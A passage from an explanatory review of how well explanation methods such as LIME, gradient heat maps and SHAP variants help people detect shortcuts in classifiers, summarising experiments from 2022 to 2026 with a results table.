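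LIME wasn't in this test, and its regions might be easier to read than a gradient map. But it has the same main difficulty, because a tag can only appear in the explanation of an image that contains it. If 2% of images contain the tag, someone who inspects ten random explanations has an 18% chance of seeing at least one such image. In the husky experiment, by contrast, the ten photographs included both of the revealing ones.

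Segmentation adds another difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues divided their images into segments for a different explanation method, but the segmentation worked for the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed for the stripes and the blur. Superpixels similarly hid the identification codes in scanned documents.

Users who know about a possible shortcut in advance face the opposite risk. They could wrongly conclude that a sound classifier relies on the tag, because the gradient-based maps also highlighted it when the classifier didn't rely on it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heat maps, lists one in which the maps helped people understand a system's problems but could also lead to confirmation bias. Adding the tag to images that lack it, as Adebayo and colleagues did, tests whether the classifier relies on it more directly than any heat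 map.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its evidence comes from computed comparisons between explanations of flawed and sound classifiers. A person may not notice the differences that a program can measure, especially without a sound classifier to compare with. People can also design classifiers so that explanations of this kind mislead readers.

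### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The most informative recent experiment used neither texts nor images. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves with a highlighted stretch and asked which of two classes a simulated classifier would choose. The rule was simple: a peak in the relevant stretch meant one class and a valley the other. Each group saw highlights that overlapped the relevant stretch to a different degree. After 20 practice trials with feedback, the results were:

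| Overlap with the relevant stretch | Correct predictions (chance: 50%) | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accurate highlights clearly helped, but most people failed to work out the rule even with entirely correct ones. The highlights showed people where to look but not what mattered there. LIME's weights have the same limitation with images, as in the example of the zebra cross's flank. Texts and photographs may be easier because people already know what words and objects mean, but that knowledge can also lead them to assume that a classifier uses an object as they would.

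Other recent studies measure different things, such as how well people can recognise an object from an explanation. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 people only the parts of a photograph that an explanation had left visible and asked them to guess the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with the new method and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP, an older region-based method. This test rewards explanations that leave the object recognisable, so a correct explanation of the husky classifier, which would show mostly snow, would do badly.

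*CafGa* (2025) lets people group words into larger units and has experts choose the most helpful of three explanations, which measures preference. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), most participants disliked highlighted words as explanations of a fake-review detector, mainly because the highlights weren't connected to any reasoning. Ratings had little to do with accuracy in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so neither result is good evidence about what people learn.

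*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) does include LIME, in an analysis of people who judged whether reviews were deceptive. Seeing the words LIME highlighted improved their decisions, but so did seeing randomly highlighted words, so some of the benefit may come from reading more carefully. None of these recent studies asked people to use LIME to find a shortcut they didn't already suspect.
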